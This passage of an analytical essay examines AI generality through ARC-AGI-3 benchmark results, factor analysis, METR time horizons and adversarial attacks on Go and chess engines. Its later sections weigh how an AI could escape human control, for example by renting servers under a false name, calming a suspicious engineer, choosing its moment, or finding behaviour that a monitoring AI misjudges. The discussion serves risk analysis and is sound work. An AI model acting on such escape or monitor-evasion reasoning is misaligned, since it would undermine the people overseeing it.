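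The earlier example of three systems and ten tasks supports this, since the systems' order changed with the method of combining the scores. But even if the weights are arbitrary, some comparisons don't depend on them. If one system is better than another at every task on the list, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. A new version of a model may beat its predecessor at nearly every task, in which case only an unusual weighting would reverse their order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument matters most when each side is better at some tasks, as with people and current AI. It would also be weaker if AI abilities tended to rise and fall together, which is a statistical question.

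Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it an absurd label. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the classifier never learned the concept and only appears to work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which suggest that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. The label is still wrong, but the mistake has a cause other than general incompetence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

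A foolish error and a brilliant result are therefore equally weak evidence about how wide a system's abilities are. A person's high IQ score may be a sign of other abilities, because these tend to go together in people, but nobody can assume that they do in a machine. Errors still matter to anyone who relies on a system for a particular job. A hospital that finds that its diagnostic program confuses two common diseases should stop using it for those diseases, however well it does at everything else.

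### Which skills an escape would take

Some well-known arguments about AI risk describe intelligence as if it lay on a single scale. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass people in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A graph of that explosion needs a vertical axis for intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel think cannot exist. But Good's reasoning relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines. An AI that was brilliant at designing AI but hopeless at poetry could start the same process, and the graph could show the speed of AI research instead.

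Escaping human control takes more skills than that, but far from all of them. The purchasing AI in the earlier example would need to know about computers, office routine and what makes people suspicious, but it would not need to fold laundry, recognise birdsong or count the letters in a word.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor scores two systems from 0 to 100 on 100 skills, and that an escape depends on five of them. System P scores 95 on those five and 20 on the rest. System Q scores 20 on those five and 95 on the rest. Ranking the systems by average score would put Q far ahead, at about 91 to P's 24, even though P is the one that might escape.

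The argument for loss of control therefore depends on a system having enough breadth in the skills that matter, and doesn't require an overall scale. Bostrom's superintelligence would have those skills, but a system could have them long before it met his definition. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would also qualify, because a system that could quickly learn to do any human task better than people would be very good at adapting to its opponents' actions, which is one part of an escape. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky observed that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that a gap of this size between AI and people would be worrying whatever it was called.

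P is an extreme case, and real systems may never look like it. Understanding what makes people suspicious probably draws on much of what a system knows about people, so an AI with that skill is likely to have many others. No one has a complete list of the skills an escape requires, and an AI that lacked one might find a way around it, for example by paying a person to do that part. Generality is therefore still a useful warning sign, even without an exact measure of it.

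An escaping AI system's odd blind spots could also help the people trying to stop it, because it might give itself away through a mistake that no human fugitive would make. But they could rely on this only if they had found the blind spot beforehand and the next version still had it.

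## Does skill carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Ngo and Drexler disagree partly about how far skill carries over to tasks a system has not practised, which is a factual question. If skill carries over well, an AI could become able to escape human control without anyone training it to, and people could infer little about its limits from what it had practised. If skill carries over badly, a developer who never trains a model in a dangerous skill has less to fear.

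It is hard to find tasks that are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet helped set up to run his puzzle tests, tried to solve this problem by inventing games.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player starts out knowing only that this is a game and that the goal is to win, and has to experiment to find out what each key does and what counts as winning.

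The designers wanted general knowledge to be of little use, so they left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games rely instead on ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and dropped things fall. Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The opening level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

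Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, using half to test companies' models and half for a public contest. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so training a model on the public games would improve its score on the private ones less.

To check that the games were fair, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play them at a testing centre in San Francisco. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with one attempt per person at each game. About ten people tried each one, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

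A typical person can't solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, although ARC Prize states that people can solve 100 per cent of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42 per cent) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

### How the score works

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human baseline, and then calculates

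**level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²**

If the human baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is its square, 0.01, or 1 per cent. An AI that took 20 actions would score 25 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost no credit. In its own tests, ARC Prize also stops the AI at five times the human count, so the slower AI would be stopped after 50 actions and score zero for the level. The score is capped slightly above 100 per cent so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the result.

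Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15, so an AI that finishes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent. The final score is the average over all the games.

The measure favours machines in one respect, because it counts only moves and a model can reason for any length of time between them. But the human baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

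### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Six months later another model had an almost perfect score. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual contest. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company.

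| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness, % | Best listed score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

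ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is based on 160 recordings of the two models playing games. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container the right way before dipping it to copy the target pattern.

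The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one new game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, so its previous knowledge carried over but led it to waste its moves.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push shapes into matching places, but Opus 4.7 kept acting on the same theory and got no further.

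### What the models could remember

Some of this weakness came from the test. OpenAI's researchers found that the standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part.

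OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. It kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. A model that cannot recall why it made its last move might win a level without learning anything from it, so the harness may also partly explain the failures in May.

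According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also had reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses, because people can build their own solutions into them. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game, but on another it scored zero with or without the harness. OpenAI's two settings differ from such harnesses because they contain no hints about the games. If the question is whether a model can learn, it seems wrong to test it without a memory that is available to its users.

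For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 private games it reserves for companies' models. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. In one run with the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and an average of 51.7 per cent fewer per level.

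Memory greatly improved Astra's score. With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 35.2 per cent with the standard harness. But memory cannot explain the whole advance, because Astra scored eight times as much with the standard harness as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July.

Astra's notes suggest that it was doing what the earlier models had failed to do. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and what steps to take, in order. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

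ARC Prize does not consider Astra an artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games lack the complexity of the real world because they have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. The games also lack opponents who change their methods, like the engineer in the purchasing example, whose behavior could not be reduced to a rule even by careful experiment.

### General learning or practice at such games

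Astra may have achieved its score because it has become better at learning unfamiliar things of all kinds, or because OpenAI trained it on many similar games.

The second explanation has a precedent. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could defeat the older puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the answers automatically. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process until millions of puzzles cover nearly everything a tester might ask. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code.

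Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out similar practice for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says in a footnote that the changes to the harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement doesn't cover what the model trained on.

Systems that people design for the test can also score highly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. It used a compressed open model on a single graphics card, with nine hours to play and no internet access. Frieder credits many separate design choices rather than one idea, so part of the intelligence behind the score was Frieder's. But the agent did not train on the test games. It tried short sequences of moves, recorded which rules it had confirmed or ruled out, and used those notes later.

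If Astra had simply become a better learner, it should also have improved on other tasks, and it did. OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 30 tests of ability, and Astra scores higher on all of them. One test involves turning software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks, so there is little chance that the answers were in the training data. The score on that test rose from 5.5 to 39 per cent. But the gains were very uneven, and on a life-sciences test the score rose by less than half a percentage point. Astra also trailed a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, by 57.2 per cent to 65 on Humanity's Last Exam, which has hard questions from many disciplines.

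Both explanations are probably partly right. Practice on game-like tasks would explain why the leap on ARC-AGI-3 was so much larger than most of the others. It would not make the result trivial, because Astra still had to discover the rules of each private game while playing it, which a lookup table of old games could not do. In Chollet's terms, even a model with a lot of targeted practice would have achieved broad generalisation, though perhaps only within the field of small puzzle games.

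This shows that models can do more than repeat what they have practised, but not how far beyond it they can go. A better test would be a new kind of task that developers have had no time to prepare for. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that call for original ideas.

### Whether abilities rise together

One benchmark can cover only one kind of task, even if its games are new. Researchers can also look for general ability by comparing many models on many tests. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, a common ability may be responsible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale of intelligence would then matter less in practice.

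Psychologists developed factor analysis to look for such an ability in people. In its simplest form, after rescaling every test to the same average and spread, the statistician supposes that

**score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ**

Here gᵢ is the common ability of model i, and λⱼ (lambda) is the loading of test j, which measures how strongly the test depends on that ability. The last term, eᵢⱼ, covers everything else, such as a knack for that particular test. The square of the loading is the share of the variance, or variation between models, that the common ability explains, so a loading of 0.9 means it explains 81 per cent. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and nothing else in common, their scores will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nobody can observe gᵢ directly, so statisticians estimate the loadings from the correlations between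 tests.

As a small example, ARC Prize's list of results had 19 entries with scores on all three generations of its test by 20 November 2026. The correlation between scores is 0.97 for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, 0.73 for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, and 0.77 for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. For these entries, that combination captures about 88 per cent of the variation.

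That figure is easy to overinterpret. Among children aged three to twelve, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, not because a single ability produces them. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more computing power and training data behind them, and their developers try to improve everything at once. A common factor could therefore reflect the size of a company's budget as much as any general ability in the model.

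The sample is also poor. Several of the 19 entries are versions of the same model family, so there are fewer than 19 independent cases. Seven entries have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5 per cent, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. The three tests come from one organisation and are far more like one another than like a task such as drafting a contract. The list also mixes scores from different harnesses.

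Even a share of 88 per cent allows large exceptions. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost the same scores on the first two tests but scored 72.44 per cent on the third. Predictions of ARC-AGI-3 scores based on the two older tests would have been badly wrong for at least one of these models.

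A common factor is useful as a warning when assessing risk. If most abilities improve together, a model that has become much better at tested skills has probably also improved at some dangerous skills that nobody has tested. But the factor does not show how good the model is at any of those untested skills.

### A skill that has lagged behind

Judging research is one ability that has lagged behind models' other abilities. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Adapter, did worse than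 guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five percentage points above or below 50 per cent. A score slightly under 50 per cent is therefore no sign that a model systematically prefers bad research, and the original 60 per cent is only modest evidence of skill. The gap between the models and the people is harder to explain by luck. Another reason for caution is that the test measures agreement with experts, who sometimes dismiss ideas that later turn out well. A model could in principle disagree with them and be right, although scores so close to chance give no reason to think this happened.

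ARC Prize suggested in the spring that reasoning models do best where they already know the subject and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. That fits the contrast between games or mathematics and research proposals quite well. A game shows whether the player has won, and a computer can check many mathematical proofs. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, and by then the field has changed. The models were presumably trained on a great deal of safety research, so they are more likely to lack feedback than knowledge.

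This weakness has mixed implications for the argument about loss of control. An AI that cannot tell good research from bad would be less able to direct its own improvement, but also less useful to people who hope AI will help them make AI safe. And a model that judges research proposals poorly may still be good at judging whether an email will make a manager suspicious, a task for which it has seen far more examples.

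### Longer tasks and wider ability

Reports of AI progress often cite the length of the tasks that models can complete, which is easy to confuse with the range of tasks they can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, puts the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025 the longest was about one hour. METR estimates that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

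These tasks mostly involve software, and a system can manage longer tasks of one kind without becoming more general. For example, a spreadsheet has a horizon of at least a week for addition, because it can add up a column of figures that would take a clerk that long, but it can do hardly anything else.

Greater reliability alone will lengthen an agent's horizon, because a longer task has more steps at which the agent can fail. If its reliability at each step rises from 97 to 99 per cent, the number of steps it can complete in half its attempts rises from about 23 to about 69. It can then do tasks three times as long without having learned to do anything new.

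Real software projects require varied skills. Over 27 hours, a programmer has to read other people's code, form a plan, notice when it has gone wrong and choose another. A model that can do all this probably has abilities that would help it outside software, including some it would need to escape. A longer time horizon is therefore some evidence of wider ability, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the tasks contain.

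The tasks in METR's new set also have answers that a computer can check, unlike those in TASTE. TASTE's finding that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks is therefore more relevant to generality than the 27-hour figure, although progress on such tasks is the hardest to measure.

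## Can a system be superhuman and still fail outside its training?

Time horizons and ARC scores both summarise performance over many tasks, so a system can have an excellent average and still fail almost every time in one kind of situation. Researchers have closely studied such a failure in Go, which computers have played far better than people for years.

### Why training leaves gaps

Training adjusts a program to reduce its average error over the situations it practises on. In simplified form, that average is

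**average error = Σ p(x) × error(x)**, summed over every situation x.

Here p(x) is how often situation x comes up in practice, and error(x) is how badly the program does in that situation. If p(x) is tiny, as with the hairless cats in the photograph example, the program can handle x terribly and the total will hardly change.

A Go engine could win 99.9 per cent of its ordinary games against people and still lose 97 per cent of the games in which a certain class of positions arises. If those positions arise once in a million games, the weakness lowers the engine's overall win rate by about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so nobody would notice it from the engine's record. Training is also unlikely to remove it, because a change that won one extra ordinary game in every 100,000 would improve the average ten times as much as fixing the weakness completely.

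A system can still fail in rare situations after a huge amount of practice. KataGo, a Go engine that volunteers help train on their own computers, had played about 95 million training games in its public run by July 2026. A class of positions that arises once in a million games would have come up in only about 95 of them.

Now suppose an opponent discovers the weakness and learns how to bring those positions about.

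| Share of games steered into the weak positions | Engine's win rate, % |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.9 |
| One in ten | 90 |
| Half | 51 |
| All | 3 |

The engine is the same in every row. The opponent has changed only how often each situation occurs, and the engine's old record was an average over a different mix of situations.

Go engines learn mostly by playing against copies of themselves, which have the same blind spots. If neither side can tell that a certain shape is weak, neither tries to create it, and the shape stays rare in their games. Self-play should still expose other mistakes, because the opponent is always as strong as the engine. In theory, idealised versions of the method end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

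### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to beat David Wu's KataGo, then the strongest Go engine that anyone could download. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate each side's chance of winning. It then searches ahead by playing out the promising moves and evaluating the resulting positions with the network. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With no search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

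The researchers trained their own program, the adversary, with a method much like KataGo's. The main difference was that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. Because the adversary started with random play and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, it first faced early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

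The first adversary won almost on a technicality. In Go, two passes in a row end the game. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

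So they trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and this one beat KataGo on the board.

### How the cyclic attack works

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive.

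The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. A human player would see the danger and defend, but KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. For most of the game it puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. Often that estimate drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

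| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins, % | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82 | 50 |
| 10 million | 72 | 50 |

More search helps, but it is slow and does not fully solve the problem. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. The adversary is therefore not simply a stronger engine. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

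The same adversary, with no further training, also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and so should win none of these games. It was also still predicting its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

People could use the adversary's attack more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including one in which the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more engines. This shows that the adversary had found a general weakness, not just a specific sequence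 of moves that confused one network.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to repair a known weakness in the Go engine KataGo. After each repair, the researchers trained new adversaries against the repaired engine, since an attacker would do the same. Comparisons of the results need to account for the number of visits, because all the adversaries do worse against deeper search. The paper estimates that KataGo needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman.

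| Defence | Attack that beat it | Visits | Adversary's wins, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| The same (May 2024 version) | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| The same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
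| The same | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| A different kind of network | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78 |

Wu made the first defence. From December 2022, he started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo then won nearly all its games against the original adversary, which had previously beaten it nearly every time. But an adversary trained further against the repaired KataGo found new rings that worked. Wu added examples of those too, and the researchers trained another adversary that beat the next version.

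They also found an attack that did not involve rings, called the gift attack. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no good reason, expecting to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, said that this rule almost never affects the right move and that similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. When Wu changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions did not change at all. It had apparently learned to ignore the rule, which is a good policy on average.

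The second defence was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or used up its computing budget. KataGo played 18 per cent of its practice games against the adversary, a far larger share than Wu had used. The final version could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but it still lost 42 per cent of its games to the last one, which had used only about a quarter as much computing power. A separate adversary, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, needed less than 5 per cent as much to win most games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the arms race made KataGo harder to beat.

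The third defence replaced the convolutional network that most Go engines use. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so information takes many steps to cross from one side to the other. That seemed a plausible reason for misjudging a ring that spans half the board, so Tseng and colleagues trained an engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The engine was weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. It still won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it with a ring. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against such a network, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

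Rarity may not fully explain these failures. In the second defence, cyclic attacks were common in training, so reducing the average error should have meant correcting mistakes against them. The network did learn to handle the rings it met, but it remained weak against slightly different ones that an amateur would handle in the same way. A gap can therefore arise because the system rarely meets a kind of situation, or because it learns each example without learning the idea that connects them.

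Wu's comment helps to explain why the second cause is so hard to eliminate. Rings differ in size, the number and type of eyes, whether the group inside is alive, and how many empty points each group has next to it. These features combine in an enormous number of ways. KataGo also has to judge complicated fights between ordinary groups, but those come up constantly in training, and too little of what it learns from them carries over to rings.

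### Repairs since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most promising published change, a network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games that the original researchers supplied, the attack's success rate fell from 70.44 per cent with a purely convolutional network to 23.91 per cent with the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at ordinary Go. But this test was easier than the one the other defences failed, because it used recorded games and nobody had trained a new adversary to look for the mixed network's own weaknesses.

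In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluated the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But he considered the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features would still defeat the network however many examples people added by hand.

Wu also described a rule of thumb that may contribute to the problem. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by checking the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is false and gives no protection. The rule fails for some groups that loop back on themselves, where two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. People make this mistake too, but most understand it once someone explains it, whereas KataGo can learn only from more games.

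Later in 2026, KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its notice *Transformers are here* that these networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. These improvements are encouraging, but stronger ordinary play was never a sign of resistance to this attack, and using a transformer alone did not stop it before.

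Outside games, developers have been through much the same cycle. *Position* (2025) describes how researchers defended machine-learning models against attacks that alter an input in a single step, and others then devised attacks that take several steps. A new defence stopped those but later failed too. Each defence was designed for a particular attack, while an attacker needed to find only one that nobody had blocked.

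### Stockfish and the fortress

A weakness matters much less if an opponent cannot exploit it. The chess engine Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an essay on a discussion forum. The highest rating any person has achieved is 2,882. Under the usual formula, a player rated 818 points below an opponent can expect slightly less than one point from a hundred games, where a draw counts as half a point. This figure is rough because engines and people are mostly rated in separate competitions, but Stockfish is clearly stronger than any person.

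Even so, the essay shows a position that Stockfish misjudged and a beginner could understand. White has far more pieces but no way to break through, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth, a defence chess players call a fortress. Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for White because of the extra pieces. Its evaluation changed to a draw only when its search came within reach of the rule that ends a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on a neural network, did no better.

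A commenter replied that the developers could probably fix this but had little to gain. Anyone who proposes a change to Stockfish has to show, over a long series of test games, that it does not make the engine weaker. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them had not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thought it would be easy to make a version that could detect fortresses but was slightly weaker overall. Minimizing average error also allows failures in rare cases, but here the developers are making that trade-off knowingly.

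The essay's author accepted that a fix was probably possible but suspected a deeper flaw. Some composed chess problems run for a couple of hundred moves. People can solve them because each move is forced and the pattern is clear, but an engine can get lost among the alternatives.

Stockfish's developers announced in 2026 that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions. They credit general refinements to the engine's search, which also helped make it stronger. So ordinary progress sometimes shrinks a rare weakness as a by-product, though KataGo's rings show that developers cannot count on this.

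### The case that gaps make a system safer

If a very capable AI tried to escape human control, people could try to lead it into a situation that it handles badly, as Pelrine did with KataGo. The Go research gives some reason to think this could work. The adversary needed a copy of KataGo's network and a great deal of practice against it, and an AI's developer has the AI's network and the computers to run it on. If the AI copied its files to a machine elsewhere, the copy would start out with the same weaknesses. The developer could take its time looking for them, at a fraction of what the AI had cost to train.

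People can also use what they know about a machine without finding a blind spot. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's best Go player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says he thinks KataGo entered a long, complicated opening sequence in the second game because it predicted that its opponent would make a mistake. Shin had memorised the answers, largely from studying KataGo, and the engine did not model an opponent who might have done that. The organisers had turned down some of KataGo's features for handicap games, and Shin would have been a clear underdog without the extra stones, but knowing how KataGo plays still helped him against a much stronger opponent.

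Gaps in an AI's skills might also give people chances to intervene. To escape, an AI would have to handle many situations it had never practised, such as renting a server under a false name or calming a suspicious engineer. Wherever it lacked the skill, it would either fail, perhaps visibly, or need help from a person. Suppose there are four such points, and people have a 40 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the AI at each. If those chances are independent, the AI gets past all four about 13 per cent of the time. People would also learn from failed attempts what to look for.

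Checkpoints of this kind would be especially valuable if AI improved gradually, because early systems would fail at several points and people would get repeated warnings. A system with no gaps might give no warning. This is a reason to welcome uneven abilities, or at least to worry less about a system that has them than its best scores alone would warrant.

### The case that they do not

Stockfish had its blind spot for years and still beat everyone, because an opponent could exploit it only by getting a fortress on the board, and Stockfish had usually won long before then. The essay draws the same conclusion about AI in general, that a system could defeat people in a struggle for control without being better than them at everything. A weakness would help people only if they could exploit it during that struggle.

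How much a rare weakness matters therefore depends on who chooses the situation. A one-in-a-million weakness almost never matters when situations arise at random, but it can matter every time if an opponent chooses them. KataGo was in the worst position because it had to keep playing on the same board, under fixed rules, against an adversary that had prepared for it. An AI trying to escape might choose its moment and avoid tasks it does badly. But people have the advantage of choosing its surroundings beforehand, including what it can connect to and whose approval it needs. They could make escape depend on a task the AI does badly, but only if they already know about that weakness.

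The checkpoint argument also assumes that failures are visible early or that the AI can detect when it needs help. KataGo usually estimated that it was winning until it was too late to recover. An AI with the same overconfidence would be easier to trap, but it would not ask for help when it reached a situation it couldn't handle. If it controlled something important, people might discover the weakness only when it caused an accident. Hospitals had a milder version of this problem with the sepsis program, which gave no warning about the cases it was missing.

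AI systems used for protection can have gaps too. Developers may use one AI to monitor another, as Drexler hoped they would. Like KataGo, the monitor has learned from ordinary behaviour, and the monitored system can search for unusual behaviour that the monitor misjudges. A criminal can do the same to an AI that protects a bank. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could learn a trick on an open-source system and then use it on a private one, much as Pelrine did with a KataGo program unconnected to the team.

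The last difficulty is that gaps close, sometimes very quickly. Many players consider a Go problem from a Japanese collection of 1713 the hardest ever composed. Until 2019, every engine, including superhuman ones, had failed on its strange shapes. That year Wu trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70 per cent of its practice games from positions in the problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that KataGo learned most of the tactics people had worked out over the years and found three new moves, which seemed to turn a three-point win for Black into a win for White by one or two points.

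Progress on general tasks can be just as abrupt, as with the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. In the checkpoint example, closing one of the four gaps raises the AI's chance of getting through from 13 to 22 per cent, and closing three raises it to 60 per cent. Exploiting a gap may also help developers close it. Go players now report positions that KataGo misjudges so that its developers can train it on them, which would be a problem for anyone who relied on those mistakes.

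The two cases are largely compatible. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack but hard to defend against an attacker who keeps looking, so people who kept looking for an AI's weaknesses might well keep finding them. That gives developers a reason to search for weaknesses, but not a reason to treat a system as safe because it makes silly mistakes. Unknown weaknesses are also a danger in themselves whenever people depend on the system. On balance, uneven ability gives people a temporary advantage against an AI that opposes them, and only if they have found its weaknesses.

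### What a game can show about general-purpose models

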